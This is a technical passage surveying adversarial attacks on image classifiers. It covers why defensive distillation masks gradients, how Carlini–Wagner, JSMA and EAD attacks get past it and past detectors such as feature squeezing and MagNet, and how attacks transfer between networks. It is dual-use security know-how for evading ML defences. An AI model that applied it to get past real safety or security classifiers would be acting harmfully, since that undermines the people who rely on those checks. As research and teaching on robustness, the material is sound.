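Papernot and colleagues didn't expect attackers to find a way round the defence. They argued that existing attacks were approximately optimal for any network, and that it wasn't clear how knowing about distillation would help an attacker. The following July, Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that distillation also weakened the fast gradient sign method. In the same month, Carlini and Wagner published an attack that broke the defence.

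### Why JSMA-F fails

Carlini and Wagner measured the logits of an ordinary MNIST network and one distilled at temperature $T = 100$. The sum of the logits' absolute values averaged 5.8 for the ordinary network and 482 for the distilled one, about 80 times as large. With logits that large, the correct label's logit can easily exceed the target label's by several hundred.

The slope of the target's probability contains the probability itself as a factor. At a lead of 400, this is about

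$$e^{-400} \approx 10^{-174}$$

The smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic is about $10^{-45}$, so the computer rounds any factor below that to zero. This happens once the lead is a little over 100. Every slope JSMA-F receives is then zero, so no pair of pixels passes the test of raising the target's probability, and the attack cannot select any pixels to change.

Papernot and colleagues found that 8 of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images had an average gradient size below $10^{-40}$ on the ordinary network, compared with 7,908 on the one distilled at $T = 100$. A probability surface can be flat around an image and still drop sharply a short distance away, so small gradients at the images themselves don't establish their interpretation that the network had become smoother.

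Part of the protection comes only from the number format. 64-bit arithmetic can represent $10^{-174}$, and JSMA-F depends only on the order of the slopes, so in principle the attack could still pick the right pixels. The code would have to compare the slopes directly, though, because JSMA's score multiplies two of them, and the product, $10^{-348}$, rounds to zero even in 64 bits.

### Why JSMA-Z fails is less clear

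JSMA-Z's gradients don't vanish because it takes them from the logits, so its failure needs a different explanation. Carlini and Wagner attribute it to the attack weighting all logits equally, even those of classes the network has no chance of predicting. Distillation makes the logits about $T$ times larger, which they argue makes this problem worse.

Larger logits can't be the cause on their own. Suppose every logit of a network is multiplied by 100. For any pair of pixels, $A$ (the summed slopes of the target's logit) and $B$ (the summed slopes of the others) both become 100 times larger and keep their signs. The score of a pair with $A = 4.5$ and $B = -5.9$ rises from 26.55 to 265,500. Every other score also grows by a factor of 10,000, so the ranking stays the same, and the predicted label doesn't change either. JSMA-Z would therefore change the same pixels in the same order and succeed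 or fail on the same images.

If JSMA-Z does worse on a distilled network, the slopes of the logits must have changed relative to one another. Carlini and Wagner's account could still be right in a modified form if, after distillation, the irrelevant logits respond more strongly to the input than the relevant ones do. They measured the size of the logits but not their relative slopes, so their results can't show whether this happens.

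Distillation at $T = 100$ could plausibly change the slopes, rather than just multiply an ordinary network's outputs. Training starts from logits that are almost zero after division by $T$, and the soft labels set a value for every unlikely class, while a hard label only pushes them all down. Soft labels alone don't seem to be enough, since Wiyatno and Xu's JSMA-Z always succeeded on networks distilled at temperature 1, although they set no cap on the number of changes. Comparing $B$ on an ordinary and a distilled network would directly test whether the slopes change.

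It's also hard to say how badly JSMA-Z fails, because the 0.45% success rate is for JSMA-F, and Carlini and Wagner say only that all the earlier attacks failed on their distilled networks.

### A small repair to JSMA

The July 2016 attack needed very little new machinery. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, divided the logits by $T$ before the softmax and took gradients of the resulting probabilities:

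$$\hat{F}(x) = \text{softmax}(Z(x)/T)$$

Dividing the logits by $T = 100$ turns a lead of 400 back into a lead of 4. The target's probability is then around 2% instead of $10^{-174}$, and its slopes are large enough to use. The division doesn't change which class has the highest probability, so an image that fools the rescaled network also fools the real one.

They also replaced the score $-A \times B$ with $A - B$ and searched single pixels instead of pairs. With probabilities, $B = -A$, so the new score is twice the slope of the target's probability. The repaired attack is therefore JSMA-F with the temperature restored, which is why dropping the pair search did not weaken it.

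Carlini and Wagner's modified JSMA succeeded in 96.4% of attempts on a distilled MNIST network, changing 36.4 pixels on average. On an ordinary network, it succeeded in 86% of attempts and changed 45 pixels on average. They warn that this comparison isn't entirely fair because they tuned the attack for distilled networks. The 96.4% success rate is still slightly above the 95.89% that Papernot and colleagues reported for JSMA without any defence.

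### CW and EAD on distilled networks

CW needs no repair because it minimises the gap between logits, and its search for $c$ adjusts to their larger scale. All three CW attacks reached every target on networks distilled at $T = 100$. These are Carlini and Wagner's average-case distances:

| | MNIST: ordinary | distilled | CIFAR-10: ordinary | distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CW-L0 | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
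| CW-L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| CW-L-infinity | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

They describe the L0 and L2 attacks as slightly worse on distilled networks and the L-infinity attack as about equal. That is fair for MNIST, where the changes grew by between 12% and 25%. It undersells the effect on CIFAR-10, where the L2 distance grew by 82% and the L-infinity distance by 77%. Even so, a change of 0.023 is only about 6 of 256 brightness levels. (The best-case L-infinity distance on the distilled CIFAR-10 network, printed as 0.002, is probably a misprint. A pixel can't change by less than one level, or 0.004, and only about a fifth of the images should need no change at all.)

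To test the effect of temperature, Carlini and Wagner trained MNIST networks at values of $T$ from 1 to 100. JSMA's success rate dropped rapidly as $T$ rose, just as in 2015. The average distance of the CW-L2 examples had almost no correlation with temperature (−0.05). If the extra 25% on MNIST is a real effect, it must come from some other part of distillation or from differences in how easy separately trained networks are to fool.

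Chen and colleagues repeated the test with EAD. Its success rate was about 100% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10 at temperatures from 1 to 100, the same as CW's. Neither attack had a limit on the size of the change.

*Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last Hidden Layer Activations for Adversarial Robustness* (Tuna, Catak and Eskil, 2022) limited CW to an L2 distance of 1.35 on MNIST. The attack succeeded on 81% of images with an ordinary network and 60% with one distilled at $T = 20$. At a limit of 2.70, both rates were essentially 100%. Distillation slightly increased the distance CW needed on MNIST, which agrees with Carlini and Wagner's averages. On CIFAR-10, CW succeeded on every image with both networks, even at the smaller limit of 0.798.

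### Which gradients distillation hides

Katzir and Elovici (2019) show in *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* that a plain targeted gradient-sign attack breaks defensive distillation, as CW does. They disagree with the common explanation that CW succeeds because it is sophisticated. In their account, distillation blocks untargeted attacks on the loss but can't block targeted ones.

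The reason is in the slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to a logit:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial Z_k} = F_k - y_k$$

Here $y_k$ is 1 for the label in the loss and 0 for every other class. An untargeted attack uses the correct label, whose probability on a distilled network is almost exactly 1. The slope for that label is $1 - 1 = 0$, the slopes for the other classes are also 0, and the attack has no direction to follow. A targeted attack uses the target label, whose probability is almost 0. The slope is −1 for the target label and +1 for the correct label, which gives the attack the same direction as CW's logit gap.

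Tuna and colleagues' results with an iterative gradient-sign attack fit this well:

| | Ordinary network | Distilled network |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, limit 0.2, untargeted | 98.19% | 2.71% |
| MNIST, limit 0.2, targeted | 90.05% | 77.77% |
| CIFAR-10, limit 6/255, untargeted | 96.75% | 15.11% |
| CIFAR-10, limit 6/255, targeted | 68.16% | 73.07% |

An untargeted attack should be easier than a targeted one, so its worse result in the distilled column is a sign of a flaw in the untargeted attack rather than of a robust network.

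Carlini and Wagner had found that the targeted attack of Szegedy and colleagues, which also uses cross-entropy, failed on distilled networks. The conflict probably comes from differences in how the loss was coded. If a program computes the target's probability before taking the logarithm, the probability rounds to zero and the useful gradient is lost, but combining the two operations into a single formula preserves it. Carlini and Wagner also reported that dividing the logits by $T$ didn't make the fast gradient sign method work, and said they couldn't explain why.

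### What the case taught about hidden gradients

Researchers now call this kind of protection gradient masking, and the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) notes that defensive distillation is an example. An attacker who knows the weights can usually undo the masking by reading the logits, restoring the temperature or choosing another loss. Adversarial examples made on an ordinary network can also fool the distilled one, without any need for its gradients.

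Carlini and Wagner concluded that anyone who proposes a defence should find out why each existing attack fails against it and look for an argument that nobody can adapt the attack. Showing only that the attacks fail isn't enough, because they may fail for superficial reasons. Papernot and colleagues had considered whether an attacker could adapt, but hadn't tried dividing the logits by the training temperature.

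Katzir and Elovici claim that blocking targeted attacks would make a network impossible to train, because training relies on the same gradients as the attacks. Their claim applies to defences that remove gradients, but not to adversarial training, which keeps the gradients and is meant to increase the smallest change an attack needs to succeed.

#### Saturated outputs

Tuna and colleagues tried to avoid that trade-off by shrinking the gradients only after training. They pass each logit through a tanh or sigmoid function before the softmax, divide the input to that function by a high temperature during training, and drop the division afterwards. With tanh, the output for the correct class is then almost exactly 1 and the outputs for the others are almost exactly −1. The slope of tanh is $1 - \tanh^2(z)$, which is close to zero at both values, so targeted attacks also get almost no gradient.

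CW barely worked on these networks. Its success rate was about 0.1% or less on MNIST and between 1.4% and 3.1% on CIFAR-10, compared with 60% to 100% on the distilled networks in the same tests. CW uses the values that go into the softmax, and in these networks those values have already passed through the flat function.

The results look like masking again. On CIFAR-10 with the sigmoid version, doubling the allowed L2 distance raised CW's success rate only from 2.93% to 3.08%. The larger limit, 1.596, is almost five times the average change that Carlini and Wagner's attack needed on their ordinary CIFAR-10 network. That the success rate barely changed suggests that the attack can't find a useful direction.

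Tuna and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the architecture and weights but uses the model "as it is", a restriction that a white-box attacker has no reason to accept. Tanh and sigmoid always increase with their input, so applying them doesn't change which class has the highest value. The attacker can remove the function, run CW on the values that went into it, and test the resulting adversarial example on the full network. Rounding may produce ties, since tanh rounds to exactly 1 in 32-bit arithmetic for any input above about 9, and the attacker would then have to push the correct label's value a little lower.

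Restoring the temperature should also work. At an input of 40, tanh has a slope of practically zero, but dividing by the training temperature of 20 reduces the input to 2, where the slope is 0.07. The defender needed usable slopes to train the network, and anyone with the weights can compute them again. Tuna and colleagues report neither a logit-based nor a rescaled attack, so their figures don't show that the defence withstands either. It would probably fail against both, though only an experiment could show how large the changes would have to be.

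## Attacks carried from one network to another

An attacker who can't see a network's weights can attack a different network and hope that the result fools both. CW and EAD examples rarely do when $\kappa$, the lead in logits required for the target class, is 0. Both attacks minimize the change to the image, so their examples end up almost exactly on the boundary of the attacked network. A second network trained for the same task has a slightly different boundary, so an image that has only just crossed the first is often still on the original side of the second. Raising $\kappa$ pushes the image further past the first boundary.

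### Crossing a second boundary

The linear classifier from the worked example has weights of (4, 3, 1, 0). Suppose a second classifier has weights of (2, 3, 1, 2) and is otherwise identical. On the same starting image, its source label also leads by 4.

The CW-L2 change for the first classifier is (0.308, 0.231, 0.077, 0), which makes its two logits equal. On the second classifier, the same change only reduces the source class's lead from 4 to 1.23. At $\kappa = 1.78$, the change is 44% longer in the same direction, and the second classifier's logits also become equal.

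A larger change doesn't help if it uses the wrong features. CW-L0 changes only feature 1, which matters half as much to the second classifier as to the first, so even raising it to its maximum leaves the source class ahead by 0.8 on the second classifier. JSMA's full-size change to features 1 and 2 transfers because it goes far past the first classifier's boundary, and it gives the target class a lead of 4 on the second.

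### The 2016 experiment

Carlini and Wagner trained two MNIST networks, each on half of the training data. They attacked one with $\kappa$ between 0 and 40 and tested the resulting adversarial examples on the other. The transfer rate rose linearly until $\kappa$ reached about 20, then levelled off at nearly 100%. At $\kappa = 20$, the first network assigns the target label a probability at least 485 million times that of any other label.

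Carlini and Wagner then repeated the experiment with a defensively distilled second network ($T = 100$), and the rate reached 100% only at $\kappa = 40$. They don't explain why. Part of the reason may be that the distilled MNIST network was slightly harder to fool even when attacked directly, since CW-L2 needed changes about 25% larger. The distilled network's huge logits can't be the reason, because $\kappa$ refers to the logits of the first network, which is undistilled.

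Carlini and Wagner found a second way to break defensive distillation, which was to make high-confidence adversarial examples on an undefended network and use them against the distilled one. They recommend that anyone proposing a new defence, even one that blocks gradients completely, show that such examples fail against it.

### The 2017 experiment

Chen and colleagues ran the distilled-network test with both CW-L2 and EAD, at values of $\kappa$ up to 60. They counted a transfer as successful only if the distilled network gave the target label. These are some of the success rates, with the EN rule for EAD:

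| $\kappa$ | CW: best | average | worst | EAD: best | average | worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.4% | 1.1% | 0% | 6% | 0.6% | 0% |
| 10 | 42.2% | 6.5% | 0% | 39.5% | 8.4% | 0% |
| 20 | 92.9% | 44.4% | 2.4% | 89.5% | 37% | 1.8% |
| 30 | 99.8% | 78.1% | 23% | 99.9% | 76.3% | 23.7% |
| 35 | 100% | 84.2% | 30.5% | 100% | 87.9% | 47.4% |
| 40 | 100% | 87.4% | 21% | 100% | 95.2% | 71.3% |
| 50 | 100% | 80.6% | 0.5% | 100% | 98.6% | 87% |
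| 60 | 100% | 67.9% | 0% | 100% | 90% | 13.3% |

In the average case, the highest success rate was 98.6% for EAD and 87.4% for CW. The gap was much wider for the hardest targets, where EAD reached 87% and CW 30.5%. EAD's L1 rule gave almost the same results as the EN rule, peaking at 98.1% in the average case and 85.8% for the hardest targets.

These examples differ from the original images much more than the ones that fool only the first network. At $\kappa = 50$, EAD's successful average-case examples had an average L2 distance of 5.76, compared with 2.00 in its ordinary MNIST attack. A distance of 5.76 is about the same as turning 33 pixels from black to white.

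#### The gradient attacks that stayed below 2%

Chen and colleagues also tried iterative gradient attacks, using the smallest budget that worked for each image, which left the image close to the boundary. These attacks transferred in 1.3% to 1.7% of average-case attempts, slightly more often than CW and EAD at $\kappa = 0$. Chen and colleagues attributed the low rate to the attacks having no $\kappa$, but a larger budget also pushes an image further across the boundary.

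A gradient attack that is allowed to make large pixel changes can transfer well. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) describes training substitute networks on the labels that a hidden MNIST classifier returned, then attacking the substitutes. Counting any wrong label as a success, a one-step gradient-sign attack that moved each pixel by 0.4 fooled the hidden classifier on between 43% and 76% of the examples, depending on the substitute's design.

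### Why CW scored 100% in one paper and 87.4% in the other

Both papers give a figure at $\kappa = 40$ for the transfer of CW examples from an ordinary MNIST network to a distilled one. Three differences could explain the gap between the two figures.

Carlini and Wagner don't specify how they chose the target labels for this test. Chen and colleagues' 87.4% is for random targets. At $\kappa = 40$, their CW rate was also 100% with the easiest target for each image, and 21% with the hardest.

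Carlini and Wagner plotted two transfer rates, one for images that kept the target label on the second network and one for images that got any wrong label. They don't say which rate reached 100%. If the first network classifies an image of a 7 as a 3 and the second classifies it as a 9, the image counts as a success when any wrong label is enough, but Chen and colleagues would have counted it as a failure.

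A high $\kappa$ is harder to reach on the first network, and an attack that can't reach it has no example to transfer. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is why transfer rates fall again at high $\kappa$, but they don't report how often each attack succeeded on the first network. If CW had failed there in 12.6% of attempts at $\kappa = 40$, and every example it found had transferred, its transfer rate would be exactly 87.4%. Carlini and Wagner plotted the probability that an adversarial example transfers, so they may have excluded failed attacks.

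The third difference probably matters a lot above $\kappa = 40$. An image that one network misclassifies more confidently should usually be more likely to fool another, yet CW's average-case rate falls from 87.4% to 67.9%, and its worst-case rate falls to zero.

Part of the problem may be that Chen and colleagues limited CW to 1,000 iterations, a tenth of what its original code allows. At their settings, a black pixel needs roughly 950 iterations to become almost white. Examples at high $\kappa$ contain such large changes, so some runs may have ended too early. EAD avoids this delay because it doesn't use tanh.

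### Shrinkage as an explanation

Chen and colleagues attribute EAD's better transfer to its shrink-and-threshold step, which they say makes it a robust version of CW. They didn't test this separately. They report no transfer rates for EAD with $\beta = 0$, which would have kept its optimiser and removed the shrinkage.

Their results give some reason to doubt that shrinkage is the whole explanation. EAD used shrinkage at every $\kappa$, yet in the average case CW transferred slightly more often than EAD for $\kappa$ from 15 to 30. EAD was clearly ahead only from 35 upwards, and most of its lead comes from the range where CW's transfer rate was falling.

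The distances also suggest that CW's optimiser did not minimise L2 distance well at $\kappa = 60$. At $\kappa = 0$ on the ordinary network, CW-L2's best-case L2 distance was smaller than EAD's (1.377 against 1.427). In the transfer test at $\kappa = 60$, where both attacks had a best-case rate of 100%, EAD's average L2 distance was smaller than CW's, even though CW minimises that measure (4.562 against 4.703).

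EAD seems to have one advantage even when CW succeeds. At $\kappa = 30$, the two attacks had nearly the same average-case transfer rate, but EAD's successful examples had a 19% smaller L1 distance.

### JSMA without kappa

JSMA has no $\kappa$ and normally stops as soon as it reaches the target label. In the tests in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, it continued until it had changed a fixed share of the features, $\Upsilon$, whether or not the label had already changed, so $\Upsilon$ served the same purpose as $\kappa$.

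With full-size changes, the average transfer rate across the substitutes was 14.70% when the attack changed 56 pixels (7.14% of the image) and 55.53% when it changed 224 (28.57%). The 2015 attack could change at most half that many pixels, so some of the images with 224 changed pixels might mislead people as well.

Reducing the change to each pixel from 1 to 0.7 roughly halved the transfer rate. The attack couldn't make up for the weaker changes by altering more pixels, because $\Upsilon$ was fixed.

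At the same L1 distance, JSMA's few large changes transferred about as well in this test as the many small changes made by the one-step gradient-sign attack. Each attack did better on some substitutes.

*On the Transferability of Adversarial Examples Against CNN-Based Image Forensics* (2018) reports a less favourable result for JSMA. The networks in this study detect manipulated images, and one test used networks of the same design trained on different data. JSMA transferred in only one case, with a success rate of 78% at $\theta = 0.1$, while the gradient-sign attack transferred in several. The paper suggests that JSMA's changes fit the attacked network too closely because it picks the few pixels to which that network is most sensitive. The linear example above shows how this could happen. But if JSMA stopped at the first label change, the cause may instead be that its images were not far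 enough past the boundary.

The untargeted version needs far fewer changes in *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks*, which also reports attacks through a substitute network. These are the transfer rates for two limits on the share of features changed:

| | Limit of 1% | Limit of 2% |
|---|---|---|
| JSMA, logits | 43% | 56.6% |
| JSMA, probabilities | 48.1% | 62.1% |
| Taylor JSMA, logits | 48.2% | 63.4% |
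| Taylor JSMA, probabilities | 50.3% | 64.1% |

Taylor JSMA had the best transfer rates overall, but its lead over plain JSMA was small when the attacks used probabilities. Maximal JSMA transferred poorly when it used logits, at a rate of 31.8% under the lower limit. The large difference from the 2016 results shows that transfer depends on the networks and the type of attack as well as the number of altered features.

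### Larger and newer networks

The MNIST experiments are a weak guide to large modern networks, and the recent evidence on CW is hard to trust. Klause and Bunzel (2025), in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, tested 14 attack settings on 20 convolutional networks, from the early AlexNet to the much larger RegNet. They report average transfer rates of 93% for CW-L2 and 92% to 93% for CW-L0, but only 46% for untargeted PGD.

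Those figures are the reverse of what one would expect, because CW looks for the smallest change and PGD uses its whole budget. Targeted PGD also has a higher rate than untargeted PGD (75% against 46%), even though its task is harder. CW examples even appear to succeed more often on other networks than attacks do, on average, on the networks they were made for (87%).

Klause and Bunzel don't define success or give a value for $\kappa$. The transfer rates would make more sense if they were the share of images that the networks still labelled correctly. PGD would then be the strongest attack, and we would expect large, accurate networks such as RegNet to have the highest figures and AlexNet and the small SqueezeNet to have the lowest. This is only a guess, and it doesn't explain the 87% for direct attacks. Until someone clarifies how the rates were measured, the 93% is poor evidence that CW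 transfers well.

Other recent transfer studies mostly use gradient attacks with a fixed budget. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review and benchmark, bases most of the methods it compares on a gradient-sign attack with momentum. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) tests seven attacks of this general kind on medical-image classifiers. Attacks made on a single network fooled other networks in about 81% of cases, and an attack made on several networks at once did so in 92.3%. Attacks carried between vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, succeeded in 91% to 93% of cases.

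Transfer also depends on the source network. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) covers 36 convolutional networks and vision transformers and finds that examples made on adversarially trained networks transfer better than those made on ordinary ones. Its high transfer rates show that transfer between modern networks is common. However, it uses a different gradient attack with a fixed budget, so these rates can't be assumed to hold for CW or EAD, whose examples depend on $\kappa$ and may be much closer to the boundary.

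## Networks that detect or filter altered inputs

Some defences work on the classifier's input and leave the classifier unchanged. A detector rejects images that appear altered, and a filter tries to undo the alteration before classification. Several of these defences stop standard CW examples, but few still work when the attacker raises $\kappa$ or adds the defence to the attack's objective.

### Feature squeezing

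Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, simplify each image and check whether the classifier's output changes. One of their squeezers reduces colour depth by rounding each value to fewer levels, so that at 1 bit every pixel becomes black or white. Another is a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of a small window around it.

They attacked 100 images from each dataset, with an attacker unaware of the squeezing. Each attack had two targets, the next label in the list and the least likely label. These are the percentages of attacked images that the classifier then labelled correctly, in that order:

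| | MNIST: no squeezing | 1-bit | 3×3 median | CIFAR-10: 4-bit | 2×2 median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | 27 / 40 | 50 / 49 | 82 / 79 | 23 / 20 | 84 / 76 |
| CW-L0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 67 / 59 | 7 / 10 | 88 / 85 |
| CW-L2 | 0 / 0 | 83 / 66 | 51 / 53 | 84 / 84 | 87 / 83 |
| CW-L-infinity | 0 / 0 | 100 / 100 | 43 / 46 | 69 / 74 | 84 / 86 |

On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 0% for all four attacks without squeezing.

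The 1-bit filter rounds each pixel to black or white at a cutoff of 0.5, so a black pixel raised by 0.3 goes back to black. The largest change in a CW-L-infinity example on MNIST averaged under 0.3, and the filter corrected every image. With CW-L2, the largest change averaged about 0.7, enough to push some pixels past the cutoff. CW-L0 turns black pixels almost fully white, so rounding does not restore them.

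The median filter removes these isolated white pixels. In a 3×3 window, the median is white only if at least five of the nine pixels are white. In a 2×2 window, two white pixels are enough, because Xu and colleagues use the larger of the two middle values. That probably explains why the 2×2 filter corrected only 39% and 36% of the CW-L0 examples on MNIST.

Rounding removes small changes less cleanly from colour photographs, whose pixels take many different values. At 4 bits, the levels are 0.067 apart. If an attack raises every value by 0.013, roughly a fifth of them move up a whole level, so the average change stays at 0.013. On these images, rounding seems to work by scrambling the pattern of small changes rather than erasing them.

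#### From filter to detector

Smoothing also damages normal images. The 2×2 filter lowered accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images from 94.84% to 89.29%. Xu and colleagues therefore use the squeezed copy only for comparison, and score each image by

$$\|F(x) - F(\text{squeezed } x)\|_1$$

The score runs from 0 for identical probabilities to 2 for complete disagreement. With several squeezers, the detector takes the highest score and rejects the image if it exceeds a threshold, chosen so that at most 5% of normal training images do. These are the detection rates for successful adversarial examples, in percent:

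| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | 100 / 100 | 83.7 / 88.5 | out of memory |
| CW-L0 | 91.1 / 93.8 | 98.1 / 100 | 98.2 / 100 |
| CW-L2 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 91.5 / 100 |
| CW-L-infinity | 100 / 100 | 98.1 / 100 | 97.9 / 100 |

Although JSMA is the cruder attack, it escapes detection most often on CIFAR-10, probably because its confidence there is low, averaging only about 40% compared with 98% for CW. Suppose an image has probabilities of 0.43 for the target, 0.40 for the correct label and 0.17 for the rest, and smoothing changes these to 0, 0.95 and 0.05. The filter has corrected the label, but the score is only 1.10, just under the CIFAR-10 detection threshold of 1.14.

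Detection rates also depend on how many false alarms the defender accepts. When Xu and colleagues cut the MNIST detector's false alarm rate from about 4% to 0.4%, its overall detection rate fell from 98% to 79%.

### Raising kappa against feature squeezing

The detector looks for disagreement between two predictions. An image that keeps its wrong label after squeezing produces none, so a more confident adversarial example should pass. Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, tested this on 100 images per dataset, with the classifiers and thresholds of Xu and colleagues. They started at $\kappa = 10$, the value in the original experiments, and changed nothing else to suit the detector. An attack succeeded if it fooled the classifier and passed the detector:

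| | CW: untargeted | next label | least likely | EAD: untargeted | next label | least likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, $\kappa = 10$ | 0% | 0% | 0% | 24% | 7% | 7% |
| MNIST, $\kappa = 20$ | 15% | 10% | 24% | 80% | 65% | 78% |
| MNIST, $\kappa = 30$ | 64% | 67% | 91% | 95% | 97% | 93% |
| MNIST, $\kappa = 40$ | 87% | 97% | 100% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, $\kappa = 10$ | 32% | 0% | 0% | 46% | 10% | 0% |
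| CIFAR-10, $\kappa = 30$ | 78% | 51% | 6% | 78% | 51% | 23% |
| CIFAR-10, $\kappa = 50$ | 96% | 98% | 94% | 94% | 96% | 90% |
| CIFAR-10, $\kappa = 70$ | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Sharma and Chen's figures for CIFAR-10 at $\kappa = 50$ contradict their claim that EAD does better in all cases. EAD did do better on MNIST, without making larger changes overall. Untargeted EAD at $\kappa = 20$ succeeded more often than CW at $\kappa = 30$ (80% against 64%), with a smaller L2 distance (2.77 against 3.02) and less than half the L1 distance. EAD ran with $\beta = 0.01$ on MNIST, which concentrates the change in a few pixels. At $\kappa = 10$, its largest change to any pixel averaged 0.88, well past the 1-bit cutoff, while CW's averaged 0.57.

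For the least likely label on CIFAR-10, CW at $\kappa = 70$, the top of the range, needed an L2 distance of 4.96, eleven times its distance at $\kappa = 10$, and changed the most altered value by 0.40 on average. Changes that large make it hard to accept their description of these images as having minimal visual distortion.

### MagNet

*MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) combines a detector with a filter called a reformer. Both use autoencoders, networks that compress an image and rebuild it. An autoencoder trained on normal images rebuilds them well, so a large difference between an image and its rebuilt copy suggests an alteration. The detector rejects images with large differences, and the reformer passes the rebuilt copy of every other image to the classifier. Some versions also compare the classifier's predictions for the image and its copy, much as feature squeezing does.

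Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples*, made untargeted examples on an undefended classifier and then ran them through MagNet. The attacker didn't know about the defence. They used 1,000 images per dataset and tried $\kappa$ up to 40 on MNIST and 100 on CIFAR-10. These are the best success rates over all values of $\kappa$:

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
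|---|---|---|
| CW-L2 | 10% | 52% |
| EAD, EN rule, $\beta = 0.001$ | 46.2% | 69.2% |
| EAD, EN rule, $\beta = 0.01$ | 87.8% | 74.5% |
| EAD, EN rule, $\beta = 0.1$ | 90.2% | 78.6% |
| EAD, L1 rule, $\beta = 0.1$ | 83.8% | 79.8% |

Each of these rates came at a $\kappa$ of 15 or 20. MagNet's reformer corrects small changes and its detector rejects large ones, but a change in between can be too big to correct and too small to detect. EAD exploits this gap well on MNIST, but CW doesn't. Raising $\kappa$ didn't help CW because the detector then rejected more of its examples.

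Lu and colleagues also tried to strengthen MagNet. On MNIST, adding two detectors that compare predictions kept CW's success rate below 4% and cut EAD's best rate to 55.6%. Larger autoencoders helped against CW but not against EAD, whose best rate rose to 94.3% on MNIST and 93.7% on CIFAR-10.

Lu and colleagues trained their own MagNet and couldn't reproduce the original paper's strong results, so their copy may be easier to bypass than the original. The L1 distances they report for EAD on MNIST are impossible. One is 0.266 where the L2 distance is 2.730, and L1 can never be smaller than L2. The L2 distances are plausible, and by that measure EAD changed the MNIST images nearly twice as much as CW did.

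### Ten detectors

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detection schemes with CW-L2, first unmodified and then with the detector in its objective. Some schemes failed so badly in the first test that they hardly needed the second. The distances are averages by L2:

| Scheme | Unmodified CW | CW adapted to the scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" class in the classifier | detects 98.5% on MNIST | always succeeds; distance rises from 2.05 to 2.26 |
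| Separate network trained to spot adversarial examples | detects 98% on MNIST | always succeeds; distance 2.31 |
| Detector on the classifier's inner layers | detects 81% on CIFAR-10, with 28% false alarms | succeeds; distance rises from 0.169 to 0.227 |
| Principal components of the image | works on MNIST, fails on CIFAR-10 | succeeds |
| Classifier that uses only the first principal components | no separate test | easier to fool than an ordinary convolutional network |
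| Principal components of inner layers | detects 62% on MNIST, with 37% false alarms | not needed |
| Statistical test on whole sets of images | fails on both datasets | not needed |
| Density estimate on the last hidden layer | works on MNIST, fails on CIFAR-10 | succeeds on MNIST; distance rises from 2.05 to 3.81 |
| Disagreement between randomised copies of the network | detects 75% on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 | succeeds in 98% of attempts; distance 3.68 on MNIST |
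| Blurring with a 3×3 average | corrects 80% of low-confidence examples | succeeds with no increase in distance |

The first two schemes work only on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, detecting 70% of the examples meant rejecting 40% of normal images.

Principal components are the directions in which a set of images varies, ordered from most to least variation. Adversarial digits differed from normal ones in the last components. Carlini and Wagner traced this difference to the border pixels, which are nearly always black in MNIST and which CW brightens slightly. The difference had seemed to be a general sign of tampering, but an attack can avoid detection by leaving the border unchanged. EAD resets such small changes to zero, so it might evade detection without being adapted, though Carlini and Wagner didn't test it.

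The randomised scheme resisted attack best. It runs the classifier many times with dropout, which switches off random units, and rejects an image if the predictions vary. On CIFAR-10, the adapted attack needed about five times the usual distance, although Carlini and Wagner still call the changes imperceptible.

They left JSMA out of the main tests because they consider it weaker than CW, and their preliminary checks support that. The first two schemes detected nearly all JSMA examples on MNIST, and the third detected 99% on CIFAR-10. The randomised scheme detected 96% of JSMA examples on MNIST, compared with 75% of CW examples. A high detection rate for JSMA is therefore poor evidence that a detector works.

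### Writing the detector into the objective

Adapting CW means giving it one function that is low only when the image fools the classifier and also passes the detector. Suppose the detector outputs a number $D(x)$ that is positive for images it rejects. Carlini and Wagner add an eleventh class to a ten-class classifier, with the logit

$$G(x)_{11} = (D(x) + 1) \cdot \max_i Z(x)_i$$

and keep the other logits as they are. If the highest logit is 8 and $D$ is 0.5, the new class gets 12 and wins. If $D$ is −0.5, it gets 4 and loses. (This assumes that the highest logit is positive.) CW then attacks the combined network as if it were an ordinary classifier, and any image that reaches the target label has also passed the detector.

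This construction failed at first against the randomised scheme, which still detected 60% of the examples. The scheme measures disagreement between probabilities, whose gradients vary too much for a single value of $c$ to work. Carlini and Wagner instead summed the logit margin over many randomised copies of the network. This raised the success rate to 98%, because an image that all the copies classify as the target produces no disagreement to detect.

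The attacker doesn't always need the defender's weights. In *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017), the attacker trains 32 autoencoders of their own and solves

$$\text{minimise } \|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\sum_j f(R_j(x')) + d\sum_j \max(D_j(x') - \tau_j,\ 0)$$

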